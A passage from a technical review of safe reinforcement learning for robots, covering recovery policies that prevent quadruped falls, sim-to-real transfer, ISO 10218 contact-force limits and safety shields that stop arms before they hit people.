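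During training, the method in *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) stores the last steps before each fall or collision. When the robot reaches a similar state, the method compares several actions and chooses one that looks unlike those that led to failure. In one period of training, a simulated humanoid lasted an average of 829 steps per episode with the method and 431 without it. Over 100,000 steps, that means about 120 episodes instead of 230, and so fewer opportunities to fall. However, the memory is empty at the start, so it cannot prevent the first falls.

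Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, collected examples of failure before the robot began to explore. People guided a real arm by remote control into failures such as hitting a wall with an object or losing a ball. From these examples, the arm's software learned to predict failures a few steps ahead and switch to a recovery movement. Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures than with the same learning method without this protection. The real-robot figure counts failed time steps, so a long failure counts more than a short one.

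Collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. In the wall task, the object was only assumed to be fragile, so the staged failures did little harm. On Solo, demonstrating a failure would have meant crashing the robot again.

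## Legged robots with a controller that takes over before a fall

A second controller can sometimes take over in time to prevent a crash when a robot tries an exploratory movement. GoSafe uses backup controllers this way when it tests risky settings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same method throughout training, so that a four-legged robot can learn new gaits with very few falls.

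### The learner, the recovery policy and the switching rule

The robot has a learner policy, which explores to earn reward, and a recovery policy, which is meant only to return the robot to a steady stance. Both policies set features of the gait, such as how often the robot steps, and a lower-level controller computes the motor torques.

The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters the trigger set, which contains states that are risky but usually still recoverable. For the simulated robot, a 24 kg Unitree Laikago, these are:

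- a body height below 0.40 m or above 0.55 m
- a tilt of more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees) in any direction
- a sideways speed above 0.5 m/s
- a sideways roll faster than 0.5 radians per second

The robot counts as fallen when its body drops below 0.1 m, so recovery normally starts well before that.

At each step, the recovery policy acts if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The robot is in the trigger set now.
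- The recovery policy acted at the previous step, and a model predicts that the learner would enter the trigger set within the next w steps.

Otherwise the learner acts. The takeover therefore depends on the robot's measured state, and the prediction affects only when the learner gets control back. Without the second condition, control could switch repeatedly between the two policies. For example, the recovery policy might reduce the tilt to 0.25 radians, the learner's next step might raise it to 0.27, and the recovery policy would take over again.

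The prediction comes from a simplified model that treats the robot as a single body pushed by forces at its feet:

s′ = As + Ba

Here s holds 12 numbers for the body's position, orientation and speeds, and a is the control input that follows from the learner's gait. The matrices A and B depend on the gait and the foot positions. Yang and colleagues prove that a larger model error or a longer prediction can make a linear system follow a safe path less closely. Their proof gives no limit on the number of falls.

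### Falls and takeovers in simulation

The simulated robot learned four tasks: walking with little energy, walking with its feet close together, balancing on two diagonal legs, and pacing, in which the legs on one side move together. Yang and colleagues compared their method with four others. TRPO does not account for safety, TRPO-N subtracts a penalty for falls, and PCPO corrects each policy update to respect a limit on falls. Recovery RL also has a recovery policy, but it switches to that policy when a neural network predicts danger.

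The new method had 48.6% fewer falls on average, with similar or better rewards. The robot still fell in 2.46% of training episodes in the catwalk task, 7.19% in two-leg balance and 9.50% in pacing, or about 1,290 falls in 13,600 episodes. Pacing differs from the recovery policy's own gait, so each takeover changed the gait abruptly and made the robot wobble, which was itself a source of danger.

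The catwalk results show how the falls depend on the switching rule. Each step of look-ahead is 0.016 seconds.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 steps, stricter trigger set | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

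Looking 20 steps ahead instead of 10 cut falls by 39% but increased use of the recovery policy by 67%. The stricter trigger set, which halved the limits on sideways speed and roll rate, prevented some falls but restricted the learner so much that its reward dropped by more than half. Recovery RL intervened most often and also had the most falls, so frequent takeovers do not guarantee safety.

### Almost five hours on a real robot

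Yang and colleagues then trained a smaller robot, the 12.7 kg Unitree A1, on three of the tasks. It learned the first two from scratch and began two-leg balance with a policy trained in simulation. On their project page, they list the time spent collecting data separately from the total hardware time, which includes walking back to the start.

| Task | Data collection | Total hardware time | Falls | Result |
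|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 94 min | 0 | 34% less energy |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 87 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than usual |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 115 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps on two legs |

The paper's main hardware result, fewer than five falls in 115 minutes, covers only the hardest task. Over all three tasks, the robot fell fewer than five times in 296 minutes.

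Yang and colleagues switched off the look-ahead on the real robot because the prediction took too long to compute, so these results do not test it. They let each recovery last one second instead. Beforehand, they also adjusted the trigger set on the real robot, using random movements, until it prevented falls. The hardware times do not include this preparation. With a looser trigger set in two-leg balance, the recovery policy started too late to get the feet into position.

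The hardware comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues left out methods without a recovery policy, which could not complete even ten episodes without a fall. Recovery RL had no falls in the first round of the catwalk task, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method. The two methods are equal if judged only by falls, but the new method's learner had about four times as much practice.

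### Whose score is it?

A takeover keeps the robot upright, but the episode's score then depends partly on the recovery policy. Suppose a robot earns one point per metre in a 30-second episode. One gait runs at 1 m/s but loses its balance after every two seconds of running, and the recovery policy then needs one second to steady the robot, so this gait covers 20 m. A slower gait walks steadily at 0.6 m/s and covers 18 m. Ranking the gaits by score puts the faster one first, although it would fall after 2 m without the recovery policy.

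Counting takeovers reveals the problem before the robot falls. If the recovery policy catches the robot 95% of the time, the first gait gets through all ten takeovers without a fall in only 60% of episodes. In one of those episodes, the robot would score high and never fall, but the count would still show ten takeovers.

Yang and colleagues subtract one point for every step under the recovery policy. Whether this corrects the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. In the example, a penalty of one point per second reduces the first gait's score to 10, below the slower gait's 18. With a penalty of 0.1, the first gait would score 19 and still win. In the real efficient-gait task, the recovery policy's share of the steps fell from 20% to almost zero, so the final score was almost entirely due to the learner. In two-leg balance, the share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the recovery policy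 still controlled most of the steps.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, distinguish the score of the two policies together from the score that the learner would get alone. They prove that the gap between them is at most

2·r·β/(1 − γ)²

where r is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and β is the share of time that the learner alone would spend outside the safe region. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a β of just 0.5% allows a gap of 100 points, when the largest conceivable gap is 200. Nobody can measure β during training either, because the recovery policy stops the learner from staying outside the region.

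SafeExplorer updates the learner from the steps on which the learner acted. This update excludes the recovery policy's actions because they do not depend on the learner's parameters and so give no direct information about how to change those parameters. SafeExplorer also trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful takeovers.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested what the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had learned by switching off its recovery policy, which often fails. Without that policy, the Ant earned 3,124 points after training with SafeExplorer, but fewer than 100 after training with a fixed penalty for takeovers, as in Yang and colleagues' method. The fixed-penalty version also fell 55,202 times during training, compared with 866 times for SafeExplorer and 37,600 for ordinary PPO, which had no recovery policy. Its switching rule differed from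 the one in Yang and colleagues' method, so the result is stronger evidence against the penalty than against their whole method.

On a simulated Unitree Go1, the recovery policy still acted in about 5% of steps at the end of training, and the score dropped without it. Engineers can accept this if they plan to keep the recovery policy on the finished robot. Otherwise, they need to test the robot without it, which brings back the risk of falling when the test is on a real robot.

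Training the recovery policy also causes falls. SafeExplorer reduced falls 43-fold on the Ant and 21-fold on the Go1, but only 2-fold and 2.8-fold when Daneshmand and colleagues included the falls from that training. Those extra falls do no damage if the recovery policy learns in simulation.

### The case for learning only in simulation

Falls in simulation do no damage, so engineers could let the learner do all its exploring there and put only the finished policy on the robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that nearly all modern research on walking robots starts in simulation. Learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which the chapter equates to months of continuous operation on hardware. A simulator can run many robots at once, faster than real time, and engineers can repeat rare accidents as often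 as needed.

*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy that uses a depth camera and the robot's joint and motion sensors to soften a fall, handle the impact and get the robot back on its feet. The policy learned from human demonstrations and simulated terrain, then worked on a real humanoid without further training. Learning on the real robot would have required repeated falls.

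A robot running a finished policy can still fall, but this can be tolerable if the robot is sturdy. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. Loose screws and glue caused the only two hardware failures, and the robot could usually continue within five seconds.

### Where simulation and reality differ

A simulator can omit a physical effect that later causes problems on the real robot. In *FALCON* (2025), a real humanoid's wrist motors overheated when it carried more than 2 kg per arm. The same policy carried more than 3 kg per arm in simulation, because the simulator limited torque but did not model heat.

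A policy that passes a test in a second simulator may still fail on the real robot. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes a walking policy that transferred successfully from one simulator to another but failed on a real Booster T1 humanoid. Software errors between the simulator and the robot can also cause failures. In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), a dancing humanoid trembled, veered and fell because random variations from training had been accidentally included in the exported policy file. The policy had performed excellently in simulation, and the file loaded without an error message.

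Engineers can collect real data to correct the simulator or let the policy keep learning on the robot, but both put the hardware at risk. *ASAP* (2025) recorded a real humanoid's movements to correct its simulator, and two Unitree G1 robots partly broke during the experiments. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) argues that simulation reduces the amount of real practice a robot hand needs, but that a new hand or task still requires some.

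Training in simulation first makes exploration on the real robot safer, because the robot starts with a reasonable policy and needs smaller changes. *SLowRL* (2026) combines this with a recovery policy. After training in simulation, a real Unitree Go2 quadruped adapted its jumping and trotting through very restricted changes to its neural network. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the simplest version adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. These changes were enough to regain the performance seen in simulation. The method took 46.5% less time than ordinary PPO and had almost no safety violations.

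### SafeAPT: a robot arm that learns not to trust its simulator

In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) measured what happens when a robot relies on safety predictions from simulation. Their Kuka arm hit an ice hockey puck across a whiteboard towards a target. The puck had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the table, but the arm's software had no information about how slippery the surface was.

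SafeAPT first builds a collection of movements in simulation. It divides the table into cells and looks for a movement that sends the puck to each one. It simulates every candidate with several amounts of friction and uses the smallest distance from the edge in any run as the safety score. It keeps the movement with the best score for each cell.

On the real arm, two Gaussian processes start from the simulated rewards and safety scores and correct them after every shot. As in SafeOpt, the arm may try a shot only if the pessimistic estimate of its safety score meets the limit. SafeAPT picks the permitted shot with the largest expected improvement.

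Each movement has 119 parameters, far too many for SafeOpt. SafeAPT instead searches over two coordinates, which specify where the puck should stop, so its models have only two inputs. It can also reuse the same collection of movements when the target changes, unlike the method that Papaspyros and colleagues used on the damaged iCub.

Kaushik and colleagues compared SafeAPT with three alternatives. Each real search had 15 shots, and they repeated it eight times.

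| Method | Violations per 20 simulated shots | Violations per 15 real shots | Best real score before a violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.07 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Never corrects the simulated safety scores | 15.73 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Collection built with only one friction value | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| No collection, searches all parameters | 1.27 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The version in the second row comes closest to relying on simulation alone. It chose only movements that had looked safe across the whole range of simulated friction, yet 29% of its real shots came too close to the edge. The task was a hard test because the target was only 10 cm from the safety boundary and the arm kept aiming for the highest reward. SafeAPT had the same collection and target, so the difference comes from learning about safety on the real table.

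SafeAPT took 120 real shots across its eight searches without a violation, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. In another simulated task, where an arm had to reach a goal without approaching forbidden areas, SafeAPT broke the limit about once in 60 trials. Its safety check, like SafeOpt's, depends on the Gaussian process being accurate.

A violation in the hockey task did no harm, since it only meant that the puck came near the edge. But the task shows why some robots need a check before the trial, because no recovery policy can stop the puck after the stick has hit it.

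### Counting falls on real quadrupeds

Learning on real hardware has become much faster. In Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues' *Gait in Eight* (2025), a 12 kg quadruped learned to walk forwards from scratch in 20,000 steps, or about eight minutes of movement. The robot had no recovery policy, so a person had to reset it after every fall.

The experiments compared a policy that sets the angle of each leg joint with one that adjusts a built-in trotting rhythm.

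| Task | Control | Falls | Total time | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, office | Joint angles | 15 | 25 min | 0.85 m/s |
| Forwards, office | Rhythm | 38 | 30 min | 0.30 m/s |
| Forwards, cobblestones | Joint angles | 19 | 19 min | 0.25 m/s |
| Forwards, cobblestones | Rhythm | 39 | 17 min | 0.33 m/s |
| All directions, cobblestones | Joint angles | 6 | 25 min | Only stood |
| All directions, cobblestones | Rhythm | 43 | 33 min | 0.25 m/s |

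The robot with the fewest falls had learned only to stand. The rhythm control never fell in simulation, but on the real robot it kept reaching the joints' safety limits, which caused many of its falls. Choosing between the two by simulated falls would have favored the rhythm control, which fell more often on hardware.

A fall every half minute would be unacceptable for a much heavier robot. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60 kg Unitree B1 from scratch in about an hour per trial, and it did not fall in any of five trials. The robot explores by varying its policy parameters from one episode to the next. Their method, ROGER, also changes what the robot earns reward for as it gets closer to a limit. The penalties' share of the reward is

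Δ = min(1, Σ(penalty/limit)²)

and forward speed gets the rest. With a limit of 0.2 radians for sideways tilt and the same for forward tilt, an estimated sideways tilt of 0.1 radians gives the penalties 25% of the weight. If both tilts are 0.1, the share is 50%. At the limit, speed no longer counts at all.

The five trials comprised 1,500 short episodes in total, which puts the upper limit on the average failure rate at about 0.2%. A wheeled frame with slack ropes could catch the robot but did not hold it up. The robot reached 0.3 m/s after 250 episodes, using short, low steps that kept it stable while it explored. The method suits walking because keeping the body level is both safe and useful. In less stable simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, the method could not rule out falls. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong accept that simulation may be better if violations during learning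 do no harm.

### Support from a robot arm or a person

In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm held a small humanoid by four elastic ropes while the humanoid learned on a treadmill. The arm moved with the humanoid, detected falls and lifted it back up. Starting with a policy from simulation, the humanoid doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes.

The arm's support could distort the reward just as a recovery policy does. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the reward rose very quickly, then collapsed in a test with the arm only 2 cm lower, because the robot had learned to rely on the ropes. Hu and colleagues got better results by lowering the arm gradually during training. They measured how much the humanoid still relied on the arm by the average vertical force on it, which in the final test was about 1 N, compared with 2.4 N for the robot trained with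 high support.

For robot arms, the helper is often a person with a joystick. Some of the failures that Li and colleagues try to prevent, such as pushing an object out of reach, damage nothing but stop the robot until someone steps in. The number of interventions therefore reflects the amount of human work needed as well as the danger.

*UniIntervene* (2026) measures interventions as the share of all steps under human control. On five tasks with a real arm, its method improved average success by 8.6% over HIL-SERL, an established way of learning from human corrections, and reduced interventions by 57%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the intervention software together with the learner and also counts human-controlled steps. This measure helps estimate how much human attention a robot needs, but it can fall when software takes over instead of a person, even if the learner needs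 as much help as before. Reporting both human and software takeovers would show whether the learner itself had improved.

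## A robot arm that learns beside a person

The quadruped Solo crashed ten times while learning to jump, which was reasonable given that its jump improved. When a bad sample can injure someone, engineers can't accept failures in exchange for faster learning. They also don't choose the safety limit themselves, because it comes from standards and machinery law.

The main standard is ISO 10218. In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of Part 2, which covers robot applications and the cells they work in (ISO, 2025). It includes contact limits that first appeared in 2016 in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that the limits did not change. The new edition now calls only applications collaborative, not robots, because even a light, rounded arm may be holding a knife.

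In the European Union, following the standard is one voluntary way to meet the requirements of machinery law, according to the Slovak standards office's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). ISO excludes places open to the public or to adults who don't work there, so the standard doesn't cover a robot that learns in a home or a shop.

### Keeping distance according to speed

The first of the two main approaches is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it. The distance it needs is

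S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes. Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions.

In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), a UR5 arm moves at up to 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and takes another 0.15 seconds to stop, while a hand approaches at up to 0.8 m/s. Before the arm stops, the hand can cover 18.4 cm. The arm moves 2.4 cm before braking and about 2.3 cm while braking, if it slows steadily. Adding 8 cm for C and 4 cm for Z gives a separation distance of about 35 cm. If the hand could move at 1.6 m/s, the distance would be about 53 cm.

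### Limiting the force of a contact

Some tasks, such as handing over a tool, need the robot to come close enough to touch the person. The second approach, power and force limiting, allows contact if the force and pressure stay below a limit set for each body part. Many of the limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults until the person began to feel pain. For impacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice as much force.

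To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the standard treats the body's tissue as a spring with stiffness k. A force F stores an energy of F²/2k in the spring. If a robot with mass mᵣ hits a body part with mass mₕ at speed v, the spring receives at most

½·(mᵣ·mₕ/(mᵣ + mₕ))·v²

The mass mᵣ is the mass felt at the point of contact, and it changes with the arm's position. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues calculated 4.26 kg for one position of their Schunk arm in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The table combines this mass with the energy limits they use for blunt contact. Its speeds are for the case where the arm traps the body part against something solid, so that all the arm's energy goes into the tissue.

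| Body part | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.78 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

For a trapped hand, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.49 J / 4.26 kg) = 0.48 m/s. A hand that is free to move has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, which raises the limit to 1.37 m/s. If the tool has a sharp edge, the energy limit for any trapped body part drops to 0.02 J, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.10 m/s.

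The standard also has a simpler rule that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. But at that speed the same arm has 0.13 J of energy, which is above the limit for the face and more than six times the limit for an edge. Thumm and colleagues therefore argue that the rule doesn't guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

The formula uses speed relative to the person, so if someone's hand hits the stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the result is 0.67 J, which exceeds the limit. Zanella and colleagues use the similar case of someone running into a stationary robot to show that safety depends on more than the robot's own behaviour.

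### How a shield checks each movement

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put a program called a safety shield between the learning algorithm and the arm. The algorithm chooses a new target for the arm's six joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs a check every 4 milliseconds:

1. It takes the next small step of the intended movement and adds a complete stop after it.
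2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it comes to rest.
3. It calculates all the space the person could occupy in that time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

With the settings they used, a joint at full speed takes about 0.23 seconds to stop. A hand could move about 46 cm in that time and the step before it, so the shield must treat everything within 46 cm of the hand, plus a margin for measurement error, as occupied.

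The guarantee works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if the shield has checked that it can stop safely afterward. The arm therefore always has a checked stop available, even if the algorithm picks its actions at random. Unlike SafeOpt, which has to learn from earlier trials which settings are dangerous, the shield needs only a model of how the arm and the person can move.

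Frequent checks also leave the arm more freedom. If the shield ran only once per 200-millisecond action, it would have to allow for another 40 cm of hand movement and would block many harmless actions.

### Learning with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, where the person's movements came from a recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. Each training run had up to 6,000 episodes.

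| | Random targets | Person blocks the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous collisions without the shield | About 20% of episodes | Nearly every episode in the first half of training, later about 25% |
| Dangerous collisions with the shield | None | None |
| Success without the shield | About 65% | Never learns to get past the person |
| Success with the shield | About 65% | Learns to go around the person |

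With random targets, the shield slightly slowed learning but didn't reduce final success. When the person was in the way, the shield made learning possible. Without it, the arm rarely got far enough to discover a way around the person, because a collision ended the episode. Adding a large penalty for collisions didn't help the unshielded arm.

The zeros in the table do not include contact with a stationary arm. With random targets, about 10% of the shielded episodes ended because the person walked into the arm after it had stopped. The person's movements were recorded and could not respond to the robot, so a real person would probably avoid some of these collisions. The simulation also satisfied the shield's assumptions, so the zeros show that the software worked as designed, but they don't measure how often those assumptions fail in a workshop.

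The shield can make the arm brake abruptly. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), the shield intervened in 2.5% of the learner's steps, and up to 7.5% early in training. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 for interventions had no effect, while 0.1 made the robot avoid them at the expense of the task.

Checking the whole 200-millisecond action in advance worked better. If the action was likely to trigger a stop, the software replaced it with either a random action that passed the check or a nearby one that did. Both versions cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps. Using random actions did not affect performance, while using nearby ones reduced it slightly. The policies then ran on a real arm near a person, but they had been trained in simulation.

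Harder tasks remain a problem. In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) trained a shielded arm on six simulated tasks. It learned to reach targets and to pick up and place objects. It made some progress at lifting a board with a person and at handing over an object, but it failed to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with one. They attribute the difficulty mainly to complicated handling and human movement, but they did not run these tasks without the shield, so the results do not show how much of the difficulty the shield caused.

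### Faster work with gentle contact

Stopping before every possible contact wastes time. The 2024 version, SARA shield, lets the arm keep moving if its energy on contact with a person would be low enough. It also checks whether the arm could trap a body part. Trapping is impossible if the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the table.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated a robot arm working in the same space. They measured how much of its route the simulated arm completed compared with an arm that had no safety system.

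| Method, with a blunt tool | Route completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before any possible contact, as in 2022 | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm with a person working beside it, SARA shield completed 93.7% and the 2022 approach 55.9%. In simulation, distinguishing trapped from free contact helped even with the blunt tool, which is puzzling because the energy limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases.

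They also made the arm hit a force sensor 100 times, with four tool shapes and limits for five body parts. No impact exceeded its limit. In another 145 collisions, the arm hit a pendulum, and the height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. That energy was always below the limit. But a pendulum receives all of the arm's energy only if their masses match and no energy is lost in the collision, so most of these readings don't show how much energy the arm had before the impact.

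Learning can make contact gentler too. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) included contact force in the reward. In simulation, the policy succeeded 87.7% of the time and broke the safety limit 0.2% of the time. On the real arm, an added shield limited kinetic energy. The arm took small objects from a person's hand in 360 trials, and the contact force always stayed below 10 N. By the earlier calculation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

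### Exploring below a collision-avoidance controller

Another option is to let the learner control the arm only within limits set by a safety controller. *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (Lundell, Krug and colleagues, 2018) ranks the arm's tasks, with collision avoidance above the movement it is learning. At each moment, the controller satisfies the higher-ranked tasks first and follows the learned movement as closely as they allow.

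Suppose a sample would move the hand at 10 cm/s towards a wall and 20 cm/s along it, but the avoidance rule allows only 2 cm/s towards the wall. The controller reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 cm/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The arm can keep moving, whereas the 2022 shield would make it brake.

In simulation, a robot arm learned to reach a point near an obstacle through episodic policy search, in ten training runs of up to 300 episodes each.

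| | Runs with a collision | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Avoidance | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Avoidance, hand kept on a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Avoidance made exploration safe but did not help the arm learn. Keeping the hand on a plane reduced the policy's parameters from 747 to 98, and the arm then learned in about 84 episodes on average. With similar restrictions, a real YuMi robot learned to grasp a box in about 16 episodes and an oddly shaped toy in 39.

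Lundell and colleagues say that exploration cannot break the higher-ranked rules, but this holds only while the arm is able to satisfy them. If something approaches faster than the arm's joints can move it away, the controller can only make the violation as small as possible. The obstacle in the simulation was fixed and known in advance, so the results don't show how the method would cope with a person.

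### What a shield does not cover

A shield's protection depends on how well its sensors locate people. If the camera image arrives 100 milliseconds later than the shield assumes, a hand moving at 2 m/s could be 20 cm from its assumed position. The sensors may not detect someone hidden behind a shelf at all. SARA shield allows for delays and measurement errors, but only up to limits that engineers supply.

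*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces the fixed limits on human movement with predictions based on camera images. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the width of each predicted region using past errors. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on people behaving much as they did in the earlier data.

The layout of the workplace can reduce the harm from a sensing error. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system in which a neural network detects where collisions are possible and slows or stops the robot. The arms also work at a height or distance that largely keeps them away from people's heads and faces, where contact limits are strictest.

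Dropped and thrown objects are a separate danger because they keep moving after the arm stops. A 1 kg part that falls one metre lands with 9.8 J of energy, which is 20 times the limit for a hand. A sudden stop could even shake the part out of the gripper. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) treats a held object as part of the arm, which helps only while the gripper is holding it.

Sharp tools need their own limits, but ISO doesn't set force limits for sharp contact. SARA shield uses experimental values for three shapes, and some of these values rest on the assumption that human skin is similar to an animal's dew claw. A needle or a spinning drill could injure someone at an energy that would be harmless with those shapes.

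Other hazards are missing because nobody specified them. SARA shield needs a map of everything that could trap a person against the arm, and that map may not include a trolley that someone parks nearby. The arm could also knock over a bottle of acid without coming near anyone.

Some filters provide much weaker protection than these shields. Wilkinson and colleagues added a filter to a large neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. In simulation, the share of trials without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, so almost 9% still had one. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), a real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with a filter and 11 of 16 without. These are large improvements, but a filter that fails that often shouldn't be a person's only protection.

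### Why the samples still matter

With a shield, good and bad samples alike may cause no collisions. They still differ in how many interventions they need, which affects the remaining risk. Suppose an episode has 400 steps and the shield fails in one of every 100,000 interventions, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. A policy that needs an intervention in 2.5% of steps would cause about one accident in 10,000 episodes. At 0.25%, the rate would be about one in 100,000 episodes.

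*SAGE* (2026) trains three simulated robots to carry a load together. It records the share of the learner's proposed actions that would break at least one safety limit, before the filter corrects them. This reveals a dangerous learner even if the filter blocks every mistake. Checking only the mean action would miss dangerous proposals among the other samples.

As with a recovery policy, the score of a shielded episode partly reflects the shield's actions. Engineers can't safely switch off the shield near a person to test the learner alone, but they can replay the sample in simulation.

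A safe sample may also do nothing to help the arm finish its task. *HRIBench* (2026) tested learned policies in scenes where a person disrupts the robot's work. The policies followed the correct order of steps almost perfectly but very rarely succeeded in working with the person, because they failed to give way, keep a safe distance or recover afterwards. A shield could stop such an arm in time, but the arm would still have to learn how to continue. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) adds that a safety intervention must not leave the task impossible to finish.

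Contacts below the limit can still bother people. The limits are based on when healthy adults begin to feel pain, and a worker might not accept fifty bumps a day just below that level. Recording the force and number of contacts for every sample would reveal these bumps, which a count of violations would miss.
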